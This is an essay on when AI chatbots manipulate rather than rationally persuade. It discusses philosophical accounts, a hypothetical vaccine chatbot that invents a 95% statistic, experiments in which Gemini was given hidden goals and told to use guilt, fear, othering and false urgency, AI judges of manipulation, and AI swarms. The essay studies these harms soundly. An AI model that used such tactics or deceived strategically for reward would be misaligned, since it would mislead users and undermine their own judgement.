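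The usual arguments against paternalism support this reply. According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons on a Kantian view, because they all deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. On a welfarist view, which judges actions by how well people's lives go, they share the fault of letting an outsider who probably knows less about someone's life displace her choices about it. So anyone who finds paternalism insulting has much the same reason to object to manipulation.

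For the reply to work, people need to be able to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, and philosophers have defined both in several ways.

### Persuading someone with reasons

Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, complain that writers often treat rational persuasion as harmless without saying what it is. They propose that A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if:

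1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it;
3. B adopts it because she recognises some of the reasons A gave; and
4. A intends all of this.

They define a reason as a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives him no reason to drink it. They exclude threats and bribes from rational persuasion and require the persuader to state the reasons openly.

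The third condition deals with cases in which someone hears a persuader's reasons and does what the persuader wanted, but not because of those reasons. Suppose a man phones a woman and urges her to replace her mobile because it is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone.

Mitchell and Douglas claim only that meeting all four conditions is enough for rational persuasion. Persuasion that fails one of them might still be rational, so it isn't automatically manipulation.

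In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at Google, define rational and manipulative persuasion by what an AI system produces. Rationally persuasive output gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. The requirement of likely damage matters because mental shortcuts are often sensible, as when someone takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it.

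### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision without her noticing, by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The weakness may be a bias that most people share or something personal, such as a fear of being alone. Susser and colleagues find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting the healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement works outside their awareness. A nutrition label, by contrast, openly gives them information to consider.

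An undisguised guilt trip is a problem for this account. Suppose a mother tells her grown son that she gave up her career for him and that he owes her a visit. He knows what she is doing, but he can't stand the guilt, so he goes. Most people would call her manipulative although she has hidden nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases have tried to hide their tactics and failed, so strictly speaking they have only attempted to manipulate. That doesn't fit a mother who never tried to hide what she was doing. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Klenk has also argued that manipulation needn't be covert.

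Robert Noggle argues in his 2025 book *Manipulation* that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Mitchell and Douglas summarise an earlier statement of his view, on which a manipulator gets someone to adopt an inappropriate mental state or to respond to a reason out of proportion to its weight. This explains the guilt trip well. If the son already visits every week, his guilt is excessive, and his mother has manipulated him even though he knows what she did.

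But some manipulation seems to leave people with the right attitude. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a video in which pictures of smoke-damaged lungs appear for a fraction of a second. A smoker who watches it might come to fear smoking exactly as much as he should. Somebody has tampered with his mind to produce this fear, yet the fear isn't a mistake. Noggle could perhaps answer that this isn't ordinary manipulation. His account fits flattery and emotional blackmail better, and those are much closer to what people fear from chatbots.

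Cass Sunstein begins another 2025 book, *Manipulation*, with an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012. For a week the company altered what 689,003 users saw, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, to see whether this changed the emotions they displayed. In the chapter *Defining Manipulation*, he suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice". Facebook's users had no chance to reflect on what the company was doing to their moods. In an earlier paper, *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he had called influence manipulative if it did not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity.

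The earlier definition probably doesn't make a manipulator of a neighbour who shouts "Fire!" She leaves no time for deliberation, but the definition includes the word "sufficiently", and nobody needs to deliberate about leaving a burning building. A harder case for the 2025 definition is a doctor who tells a patient to take his pills and not bother with the leaflet, because he wouldn't understand it. She shows no respect for his capacity to deliberate, but she is openly paternalistic, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. Sunstein accepts that there is no single definition and says only that his covers many cases, so a few exceptions don't refute him.

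Philosophers still debate what manipulation is and whether it is wrong. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies introduce an exchange between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen on both questions and promise commentaries by four more authors in March 2027.

### Four ways to urge a vaccination

Suppose a vaccine halves the risk of hospitalisation from a winter illness and gives one person in ten a day of fever. A health service runs a chatbot that urges people to get vaccinated. Nadia hasn't decided whether to do so, and the vaccine would be good for her. In every version of this example, she talks to the chatbot and then gets vaccinated.

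- (a) The chatbot tells her about the lower risk and the fever, and says where the figures come from.
- (b) It tells her about the lower risk and makes several other true points in the vaccine's favour, but leaves out the fever.
- (c) It has spent weeks telling her that it worries about her and misses her. When the vaccine comes up, it says it couldn't bear to lose her.
- (d) It tells her that the vaccine cuts the risk by 95%.

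None of these philosophers has ruled on Nadia's case, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| Version | Mitchell and Douglas: rational persuasion? | Susser and colleagues: manipulation? | Noggle: manipulation? | Sunstein: manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sound evidence | Yes | No | No | No |
| (b) Only favourable evidence | Yes | If the omission misleads her | If she ends up with a mistaken view | If the missing fact is crucial |
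| (c) Feigned friendship | Fails the conditions | Yes, unless she sees through it | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Invented statistic | Fails the conditions | Yes, because it is deception | Yes | Deception, which he treats separately |

On every account of manipulation, version (a) is unobjectionable and version (d) is wrong, though the accounts differ over what to call (d). Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, while Sunstein distinguishes the two. This makes little moral difference if lies and manipulation are wrong for similar reasons, but it could matter legally. The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by naming both in its ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Kong 2025, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*).

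The verdict on (c) depends partly on what Nadia knows. If she understands that the chatbot is software and enjoys its affection as she would enjoy a character in a novel, the influence is no longer hidden. If she also gives its plea no weight, she has made no mistake. El-Sayed and colleagues are stricter. They hold that because AI systems can't have emotions or bonds, there is always some risk of deception when they behave as if they did. But they point out that people listen more readily to sound arguments from someone they trust. A friendly manner could therefore help Nadia take in the evidence, as long as the chatbot doesn't use imaginary grief as part of its case.

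The accounts disagree about (b). It meets all of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, because the lower risk is a genuine reason to have the vaccine and Nadia acts on it. On Susser and colleagues' account, the omission is manipulative if it leads her to believe falsely that the vaccine has no side effects, though the influence is harder to call hidden if she knows that the chatbot's job is to promote the vaccine. On Noggle's account, she might have given the benefits the weight they deserve even though she never heard about the fever. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein says that manipulation might "hide crucial information", which leaves open whether a day of fever is crucial, as it could be if she has a job interview the next morning.

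### True but selective evidence

Even the honest chatbot in (a) has chosen which facts to mention, since nobody can mention everything. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) give the selective use of facts as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion.

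Mitchell and Douglas use an example to show how badly true statements can mislead. Charles wants to know whether the corner shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is unexpectedly closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window gives the usual times, and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and would ordinarily be good evidence that the shop is open. Daphne has therefore deceived Charles while meeting Mitchell and Douglas's four conditions for rational persuasion.

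Mitchell and Douglas also discuss an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs to conservative workers and saves his support for gay rights for a gay and lesbian group, without telling that group that he plans to cut AIDS research. Mills thinks this is acceptable because he can't cover every policy at every meeting and may reasonably concentrate on what each audience cares about most. They reply that he is choosing topics by what will win votes. The group may care about medical research just as much as about rights, and he avoids the subject for that very reason.

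Their reply suggests asking why the speaker left something out. If the chatbot omits the fever because Nadia asked for a one-sentence answer, it is only being brief. If it omits the fever because people who hear about it are less likely to book an appointment, it is treating her likely judgement as an obstacle. Leaving things out is also easier to excuse when everybody expects it. A barrister presents only one side, but the jury knows this and also hears the other side. Nadia may know that the chatbot is an advocate but not know what an opponent would have told her.

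### More claims than anyone can check

In the trials, chatbots persuaded people largely by making many factual claims. Mitchell and Douglas's third condition helps explain when this is a problem. If Nadia gets the vaccine because of two or three facts that she understood, the chatbot has rationally persuaded her, and the other thirty facts were unnecessary. But she might instead have lost track and concluded that anything with so many facts behind it must be right. In that case the length of the list persuaded her, not the reasons in it, and she is like the woman who replaced her phone because of the poor sound.

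The chatbot's messages could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from the messages alone whether it had rationally persuaded her.

El-Sayed and colleagues say that someone who argues in a language or jargon his listener can't follow is manipulating her under the guise of rational persuasion, because rational persuasion has to take account of what the listener can understand. Presenting a large number of simple claims might also be manipulation if she can follow each of them but can't weigh them all together. The number alone can't be enough, since an encyclopaedia article also contains more claims than most readers could check. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when the persuader relies on the listener losing track.

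Even weak evidence can influence people if there is enough of it. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues on the scientific consensus about climate change. Some participants were told both that 97% of climate experts believe humans are causing it and that 31,000 supposed scientists had signed a petition to the contrary. The two claims cancelled each other out. To most people, 31,000 probably sounds like a lot of scientists, and cancelling out the consensus message is enough for someone who only wants to keep the public unsure.

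### Emotions that fit the facts

Suppose the chatbot tells Nadia that her grandmother, who is having chemotherapy, could catch the illness from her and die. This may well frighten her. If the claim is true, the fear is appropriate, and she would understand her situation less well without it. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* similarly suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about wanting to do something seriously immoral.

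Noggle's account explains these cases most easily, because an emotion in proportion to the facts is not a mistake. It is less helpful when the persuader times the appeal for a weak moment. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist who shows advertisements only to people he suspects of depression, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulative even if the advertisement contained only his phone number and the people who saw it needed his help. By the same reasoning, the chatbot could turn a fair warning about Nadia's grandmother into manipulation by saving it for three in the morning, when it has learned that Nadia lies awake worrying.

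### When nobody intends to manipulate

Susser and colleagues' definition and Mitchell and Douglas's fourth condition both require intentions, which an AI system may not have. McKenna's solution is to treat the provider as the persuader, which works if the health service told its chatbot to exaggerate. But the service might only have rewarded the chatbot during training for each vaccination booked, and the chatbot might have started inventing statistics as a result. In that case, nobody intended version (d), though Nadia hears the same false figure.

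Jones and Bergen describe several ways to define deception by AI without settling whether it has beliefs or intentions. Under the simplest, any output that leads people to believe something false is deceptive. This doesn't distinguish random errors from falsehoods that a system produces because training rewarded them. They therefore use the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers when it has an incentive or instruction to do so, but gives false ones when those are rewarded more. If the chatbot gives a doctor the correct figure but tells hesitant patients 95%, that is good evidence of strategic deception.

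They say apparently deceptive behaviour may come from examples in the text a model learned from, direct rewards during later training, or instructions in the conversation. The source affects who is to blame. An operator who instructs a chatbot to mislead people is a manipulator in the ordinary sense, while one who carelessly rewarded the chatbot for bookings is closer to the maker of a faulty thermometer. Nadia has grounds to complain about both, but only the first has clearly shown contempt for her judgement.

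### When giving reasons is wrong

Mitchell and Douglas developed their definition to show that rational persuasion can be wrong. They list five features that can make influence wrong: it interferes with someone's autonomy, leads her into a mistake, treats her as less than an equal, harms her, or comes from someone who has no standing to influence her in that way. Each feature counts against the influence, though something else might outweigh it. Persuasion that uses only reasons can have any of these features, as when Daphne uses facts to lead Charles into a mistake.

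Mitchell and Douglas illustrate standing with the example of Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant and is wondering whether to have an abortion. She wants to think alone before she asks anybody for advice. An algorithm infers her situation from her online activity and shows her posts by Alice, an online celebrity whom she has long followed and who has come to feel like a friend. The posts contain good reasons for choosing one option. Alice may be right about all of it, but she is practically a stranger, and she has interrupted thinking that Bertha wanted to do for herself. Mitchell and Douglas think the posts would be even more disrespectful if they reached Bertha after she had decided, because they would imply that she had chosen badly.

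An assistant that guessed that someone was pregnant and volunteered its arguments would raise the same problem. Mitchell and Douglas don't say how serious such wrongs are, and a few unwelcome posts may not be very serious.

A reply to them, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, considers someone choosing between two camps that recommend very different diets. Both camps have factual and scientific arguments, and he can't tell whose are stronger. Even if neither camp lies to him, he may therefore be won over by whichever reaches him first, with possibly disastrous consequences for his health. If most people put such questions to the same assistant, the camp it presents first could gain a large advantage.

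These examples partly support the reply to the critique, because someone who objects to what Daphne or Alice did is clearly siding with Charles or Bertha. They also show that whether persuasion is manipulative or rational doesn't determine whether it is wrong. A company could promise never to manipulate its users and still mislead them with well-chosen facts.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

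El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the harm that comes from the outcome of persuasion from the harm that comes from the process. Outcome harm is a result of what people go on to believe or do. An AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and he might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the way the system changed his mind, whatever he did afterwards. In their view, manipulation harms people's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking in this way, while rational persuasion does no process harm. (Mitchell and Douglas would presumably disagree about rational persuasion, since Alice interferes with how Bertha makes her decision.)

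They have several reasons for concentrating on process. People agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad, and advice to count calories can help one person but endanger another who is underweight. The process is also easier to address than an outcome with many causes. Technology companies had mostly concentrated on outcomes. A long conversation gives an AI system time to adjust its tactics or to influence someone in steps too small to notice. People who have been manipulated are also more likely to make choices that are bad for them, so preventing process harm should prevent some outcome harm.

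The reply to the critique has to rest on how Nadia was persuaded, because her outcome is equally good in all four versions and so can't explain what was wrong with the feigned friendship or the invented statistic. Susser and colleagues hold that even purely benevolent manipulation does some harm because it damages the way a person decides. They allow that a great enough benefit, such as saving the person's life, could justify it.

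Suppose a different chatbot honestly sets out the case against the vaccine, and Nadia weighs it and decides not to have the injection. Someone who objects only to the outcome has to say that she judged badly or that she should not have heard the case. This is what proponents of the critique find disrespectful. Objecting to the invented statistic doesn't require criticising Nadia's reasoning, or even finding out whether she had the vaccine.

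*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, challenges the idea that manipulation attacks people's capacity to judge. It argues that someone can be manipulated while fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology makes people less so. In the example of the invented statistic, Nadia reasons well from the figure she has heard, and she will reason just as well tomorrow. Supporters of the reply can still defend it by making a more modest claim, that the chatbot wronged her by feeding her judgement false information. They would need evidence to claim that it had weakened her judgement.

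The European ban requires both kinds of harm. In the text Kong quotes, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The chatbot that invents a statistic would probably fall outside the ban, because the vaccine is good for Nadia. Requiring both may be sensible for a law with heavy penalties, but it means the wrong done to her judgement is not enough for the ban to apply.

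### Which warnings the reply can defend

The reply works against the charge of disrespect only when a warning is about manipulation or a similar wrong in how a persuader treats a listener. Warnings about Barnes's avatar, which may lie and fake evidence, clearly meet this condition. So do warnings about the virtual partner in Burtell and Woodside's example, if it uses a man's affection to turn him against a candidate. But Burtell and Woodside's broad definition of persuasion also covers good arguments, and someone who thinks it's dangerous for AI to change minds with good arguments can't claim to object only to manipulation.

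The reply does not cover McKenna's worry about a handful of companies dominating public debate, because he sets aside misinformation and bad actors and considers AI that offers people genuine arguments and evidence. That worry may be a good reason for concern, but it needs a separate defence.

A critic might also say that calling people easy to manipulate is just another way of calling them gullible. This objection is weak against warnings about lies, since anyone can believe a false figure they can't check, but it is stronger against warnings about biases. Kong, for example, argues that persuasion aimed at fast, automatic thinking is risky. People do much of their thinking that way and often do it well, so a warning that treated every appeal to it as manipulation would imply that they are rarely competent to judge. To avoid implying this, anyone giving such a warning has to show that a particular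 technique leads people to make mistakes.

If they confine their warning to manipulation, they also can't treat the whole average effect in the British trial as a measure of the danger. That average includes people who heard a good argument and people who believed a false claim, and nobody has worked out how much of the effect was due to manipulation. Because catastrophic risk depends on outcomes, even proof that a chatbot manipulates everyone it talks to would not show that the results would be catastrophic.

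## Testing language models for manipulation

In an invented case like Nadia's, we can stipulate why the chatbot left out the fever and why she got vaccinated. A company testing its model, or a regulator enforcing a ban, has only transcripts and perhaps a questionnaire. If they can't tell manipulation from honest argument using these, a rule against manipulation gives people little protection from an official who wants to suppress arguments he dislikes.

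In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The Google DeepMind team based its definition of manipulation on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, adding that the manipulator gets around or weakens a person's reasoning deliberately. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025.

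### Cards, chatbots and hidden goals

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again. Some considered a public policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

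About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. In half of these chats, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, which is hard to reconcile with its hidden goal.

The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who first leaned against the side the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the study's counts.

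| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model clearly did better than the cards, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. On health, only the version told to manipulate did better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it duller to talk to, and participants did find it more repetitive on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

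The researchers also gave people a chance to act on their views. About 34% of those who read the policy cards signed a petition for the favoured side, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two versions of the model. Participants could also give part of their bonus to a campaign group, though the researchers told them afterwards that the groups were invented. The differences in donations were too small to distinguish from chance. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British or American users may not apply to users elsewhere.

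### Whether more manipulation worked better

To count manipulation, the researchers chose eight tactics, which they call cues, with advice from outside experts:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering", or blaming and disparaging an out-group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user
- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
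- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal.

On policy, the version told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other version but changed about the same number of minds, so how often the model manipulated was a poor guide to how well it persuaded there. The version told to manipulate did change more minds on health, and on finance it was better at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way (49% against 42%). But the researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations and did not count cues in the others, so we can't tell how much more manipulative that version was on health or finance.

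People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group or raised doubts about the user's surroundings. If guilt does put people off, that modestly supports the critique's claim that people can judge arguments for themselves. However, the model may have turned to guilt only after someone had begun to resist. The researchers also tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

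It is even harder to say what changed a particular person's mind. The experiment did not include a chatbot that argued openly for one side without manipulation. The chatbots may have done better than the cards simply because people could ask them questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped participants with the technical details of the funds. They therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. A better test would give two chatbots the same facts and let only one use guilt or fear. That would show the average effect of the added pressure, but not whether a given voter had yielded to it.

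### Labelling words

The judge in this experiment read what Gemini wrote but couldn't see how it affected anyone's reasoning. If a chatbot says that facial recognition has put innocent people in jail, one person might panic and stop thinking about the benefits, while another might look up the cases and weigh them against the crimes the technology could solve. The judge would have to give the statement the same label in both cases.

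Identifying manipulation also requires an opinion about facial recognition. The researchers define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents a new one, and one of their own cards mentions documented cases of innocent people being jailed. Whether a chatbot exaggerates when it dwells on those cases depends on how common such mistakes are and how much they matter. Othering raises the same difficulty because its definition includes unfair blame.

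The AI judge was right on 95% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a deliberately difficult set, it matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time. Most ordinary messages are easier than these, so the judge does better than 57% overall. In a small sample of the difficult cases, experts and laypeople agreed with each other no better than chance. The experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

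Other researchers have found somewhat better agreement on dialogues that they did not select for difficulty. Agreement among the students who labelled conversations for *MentalManip* (2024) was 0.596 on a similar scale, and among those who worked on *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) it was 0.429. The *SELF-PERCEPT* students found anger and shaming fairly easy to label but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue, tried to include only cases on which a majority of labellers agreed. This makes the data cleaner but leaves out the disputed cases, where a regulator would most need help.

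Using an AI judge doesn't remove the disagreement. *CogManip* (2026) compared AI and human scores for 1,680 dialogues. Some people used the whole range from 0 to 120, while most of the AI's scores fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for these habits, the correlation was 0.459. That leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation unexplained, though the researchers take it as strong evidence that the judge is consistent with people. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), language models persuaded people well in debates, but their evaluations of the debates agreed with people's at close to chance level.

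People agree on manipulation well above chance when the cases are reasonably clear, so the concept has some shared meaning. A developer could sensibly use people's labels to test whether a new model relies on guilt more than the last one did, because many of the labeling errors would affect both models equally. The labels are a much weaker basis for ruling that one particular argument was manipulative.

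### What a model can do and what it tends to do

If a model manipulates people when instructed to, that shows it can, which is what matters if the fear is that a propagandist will misuse it. It doesn't show that the model would manipulate anyone unprompted. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) says that the team simulated misuse and that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

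The 8.8% figure is closer to a measure of how inclined the model is to manipulate, but that model still had a hidden goal. The closest test of an ordinary assistant used simulated conversations, in which a language model played the user. The judge found cues in 1.9% of Gemini's replies when it was told only to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The last two figures are more than double those from conversations with real people, so 1.9% may be too high as well.

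Ability is also hard to summarise in one score. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, mostly with other language models as the listeners. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was only 0.25, whereas tests of a single ability should have ranked the models in roughly the same order. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

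Refusals explain part of this. One test asks the model to play a con artist who talks people into donating money. A model that refuses scores zero, just like one that tries and fails, even though the model that refused might be very good at the task. Refusals were most common on the manipulation tests and lowered the agreement between rankings by about a quarter. Scoring them as zero is reasonable for measuring how a model behaves as released, but very misleading for measuring what it could do without its safeguards. The manipulation tests did not agree with one another either, though Dementaviciute and colleagues call this pattern only indicative because they had so few tests.

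Zaman and colleagues reportedly ranked six models in each of six settings by how often they manipulated, and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.055 on average). A company that finds little manipulation when its model discusses tax therefore has little basis for saying the model won't manipulate a lonely user.

### McKenna's political argument

Better tests would not solve every problem. Suppose a law lets chatbots argue for a position only if they are truthful, balanced and well meant. McKenna argues that people will disagree about whether a chatbot meets conditions like these, because they already disagree about what is true, what counts as balance and whose intentions are good.

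McKenna's example is a new vaccine that has passed the usual safety checks but needs very high uptake, perhaps above 95%, to protect the whole population. Health officials use persuasive AI to win over hesitant people. Those who trust the vaccine will probably see a useful public service, while those who think its risks outweigh its benefits will see the state using a powerful technology to push them into a mistake. The conditions can't settle this dispute, because each side will apply them according to its own view of the vaccine. McKenna expects people to fight about the conditions too, and each fight to make them more suspicious of the technology.

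People can disagree about how much a balanced conversation should say about side effects. Nadia's health service might think that a day of fever deserves one sentence. A sceptic might want half the conversation to be about side effects, including rare ones that researchers haven't confirmed. We can't tell who is right by counting sentences, because how much to say depends on how serious the side effects are.

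A rule that seems to be only about method can still be open to the charge of paternalism. For example, an official who enforces a ban on appeals to fear may believe that facial recognition is safe. He will then find warnings about it exaggerated, class them as manipulation and block a chatbot that gives them, while a colleague who distrusted the police would have allowed them. A citizen who had considered the warnings and agreed would learn that the state regards her as a victim. The official has substituted his judgement of the argument for hers, though he may sincerely believe that he only applied a neutral test.

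King's summary raises a similar problem. She describes beneficial persuasion as helping people make choices in their own interest, and manipulation as tricking them into harmful choices. Somebody then has to decide which choices are harmful. That is easy enough when a chatbot sells fake medicine, but on tax or policing it would mean deciding the political question.

McKenna's argument is strongest on questions like these. It is weaker when a health service claims a 95% reduction in risk but its own trial found 50%, because supporters and sceptics can check the claim against the same trial report. Disagreement about borderline cases also doesn't make a rule useless, since courts apply standards such as negligence despite it. But a government has a much bigger stake in political arguments than a judge normally has in a car accident case, so its mistakes in applying a rule are more likely to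 favour one side.

### Checks that don't take sides

Supporters of a rule against manipulation can reply that investigators can detect some deception without settling the disputed question. Investigators can check whether the chatbot claimed to be a nurse, whether the study it cited exists, and whether the clinic was about to run out of doses when the chatbot told Nadia to book that night. They should reach the same answers whatever they think of the vaccine.

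Even these checks have limits. A stated deadline is easy to verify, but "we must act on climate change before it is too late" is a political claim about urgency, and officials would have to take a side to call it false. It is also much easier to prove that a study exists than to prove that the chatbot described it fairly.

Investigators could also check for hidden goals if they could read the instructions that an operator gives its chatbot. Participants in the policy experiment might have welcomed such a check. On average, they rated the model with only a hidden goal 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and the one told to manipulate 3.5, although both had instructions to argue for one side. But reading the instructions would not reveal a slant that came from training.

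Checks on identity, sources and deadlines would probably have missed most of the manipulation that the AI judge found. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt, and a chatbot can use all three while being honest about what it is, where its facts come from and how much time the user has. Nobody can calculate the exact share from this experiment, because the researchers didn't count false identities or invented sources. The checks would also miss the chatbot that leaves out Nadia's fever and the one that waits until three in the morning to mention her grandmother.

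The frequency of appeals to fear and guilt may be a poor measure of the harm from missing them, since they were associated with less success. But othering and raising doubts about the user's surroundings were associated with more success, and the narrower checks would often miss those too. A regulator who wanted to catch them would have to decide when blame is unfair and which institutions deserve doubt. Citizens make those judgements when they vote, so penalties are much easier to defend when they depend on the narrower checks.

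## Dangers that do not depend on gullible citizens

McKenna thinks the public could be misled even if every chatbot told the truth, put no pressure on anyone and talked only to people who weigh arguments well. This is because people can only weigh the arguments that reach them. He calls the supply of arguments on public questions the "marketplace of arguments". Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people depend on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to produce arguments and pass them on. Ideally, they get a representative sample, with the main arguments on every side and the weaker ones in proportion.

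Contributing to this marketplace takes time and effort, which limits how much each person can add. A company with a leading language model could add thousands of arguments in minutes. McKenna worries about the quantity of arguments and who controls it, so the concern applies even if AI is no more persuasive than people and the companies have no bad intentions.

### When 95 arguments in 100 come from one side

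Suppose there are 50 good arguments for cutting a tax and 50 against. A reader starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1 that the cut is a good idea. Each argument for the cut multiplies her odds by 1.02, and each argument against divides them by 1.02. If she reads all 100, they cancel out and she stays undecided.

Now suppose a company floods the debate with new arguments of the same quality, so that 95 of the 100 she reads favour the cut. The five against it cancel five of those, which leaves 90:

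odds = 1.02⁹⁰ ≈ 5.9

She is now about 86% confident that the cut is a good idea, though she read everything and gave no single argument too much weight. Real arguments overlap, so the ninetieth would add less than the first, and a real reader's confidence would shift less than this, but still in the direction the company wanted.

If she knew that one company had supplied the 95 arguments, she could ignore how many there were. She might then be undecided again, but she still wouldn't know the 45 arguments against the cut that she never read. Felix Simon, who wrote Transformer's article on AI and democracy, expects people to discount what chatbots tell them when they disagree with it, as they already do with politicians and news media they dislike. That would keep some people from being persuaded. But someone who discounts whatever she dislikes will reject good arguments too, and her own preferences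 will skew her sample instead of the company's.

The example also assumes that the arguments are really balanced. People disagree about that in most disputes, as McKenna acknowledges. On whether smoking causes cancer, a ratio of 95 to 5 might be too generous to the doubters. Anyone correcting an imbalance by adding or removing arguments therefore has to decide what the right balance is. An official who did so would be judging arguments on the public's behalf.

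A proponent of the critique can reply that concentrated power over public debate is an old problem with less intrusive remedies. Newspaper owners and broadcasters have long been able to favour one side, and governments can limit how many outlets one person owns or make owners disclose their interests without judging anyone's arguments. McKenna himself compares his worry to existing worries about the few technology companies that control much of what people see online. Competition may be easier in AI, because a small, freely available model did well in the British trial. But a rival also needs an audience, and a few companies run the assistants that most people already use.

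*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology, describes a problem that competition wouldn't solve. If AI becomes far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, finding an argument convincing will no longer be a good reason to accept its conclusion, because an AI system could have made the opposite conclusion equally convincing. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. If you learn that red lamps are shining on a wall, you can no longer tell from its red appearance that the wall is red, though it may be. Similarly, a careful reader might have to give up opinions she had reached by good reasoning, while a careless one would keep them.

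This argument relies on the paper's forecast that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes. Today's systems aren't clearly that persuasive, since AI's lead over the coached debaters in the 2026 experiments depended on writing more and faster.

### Many voices with one operator

People also judge claims by how many others accept them, which makes sense when the others made up their minds separately. Suppose ten strangers each report that a polling station has closed, and each is right 60% of the time. Each independent report multiplies the odds of closure by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so if the odds were even at first, ten reports raise them to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one person wrote all ten, together they are no more evidence than a single report, and they are no evidence at all if he would have written them whether or not the station had closed.

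AI could let one operator fake this kind of agreement on a large scale, according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which Science published in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to people's responses as they happen;
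- need little human oversight; and
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) mostly repeat the same message, so people and software can spot the copies. In an AI swarm, one persona might discuss football for months and another might swap recipes before either mentions an election. The swarm could then introduce the same claim into left-wing and right-wing groups, so that it seems to have support from both.

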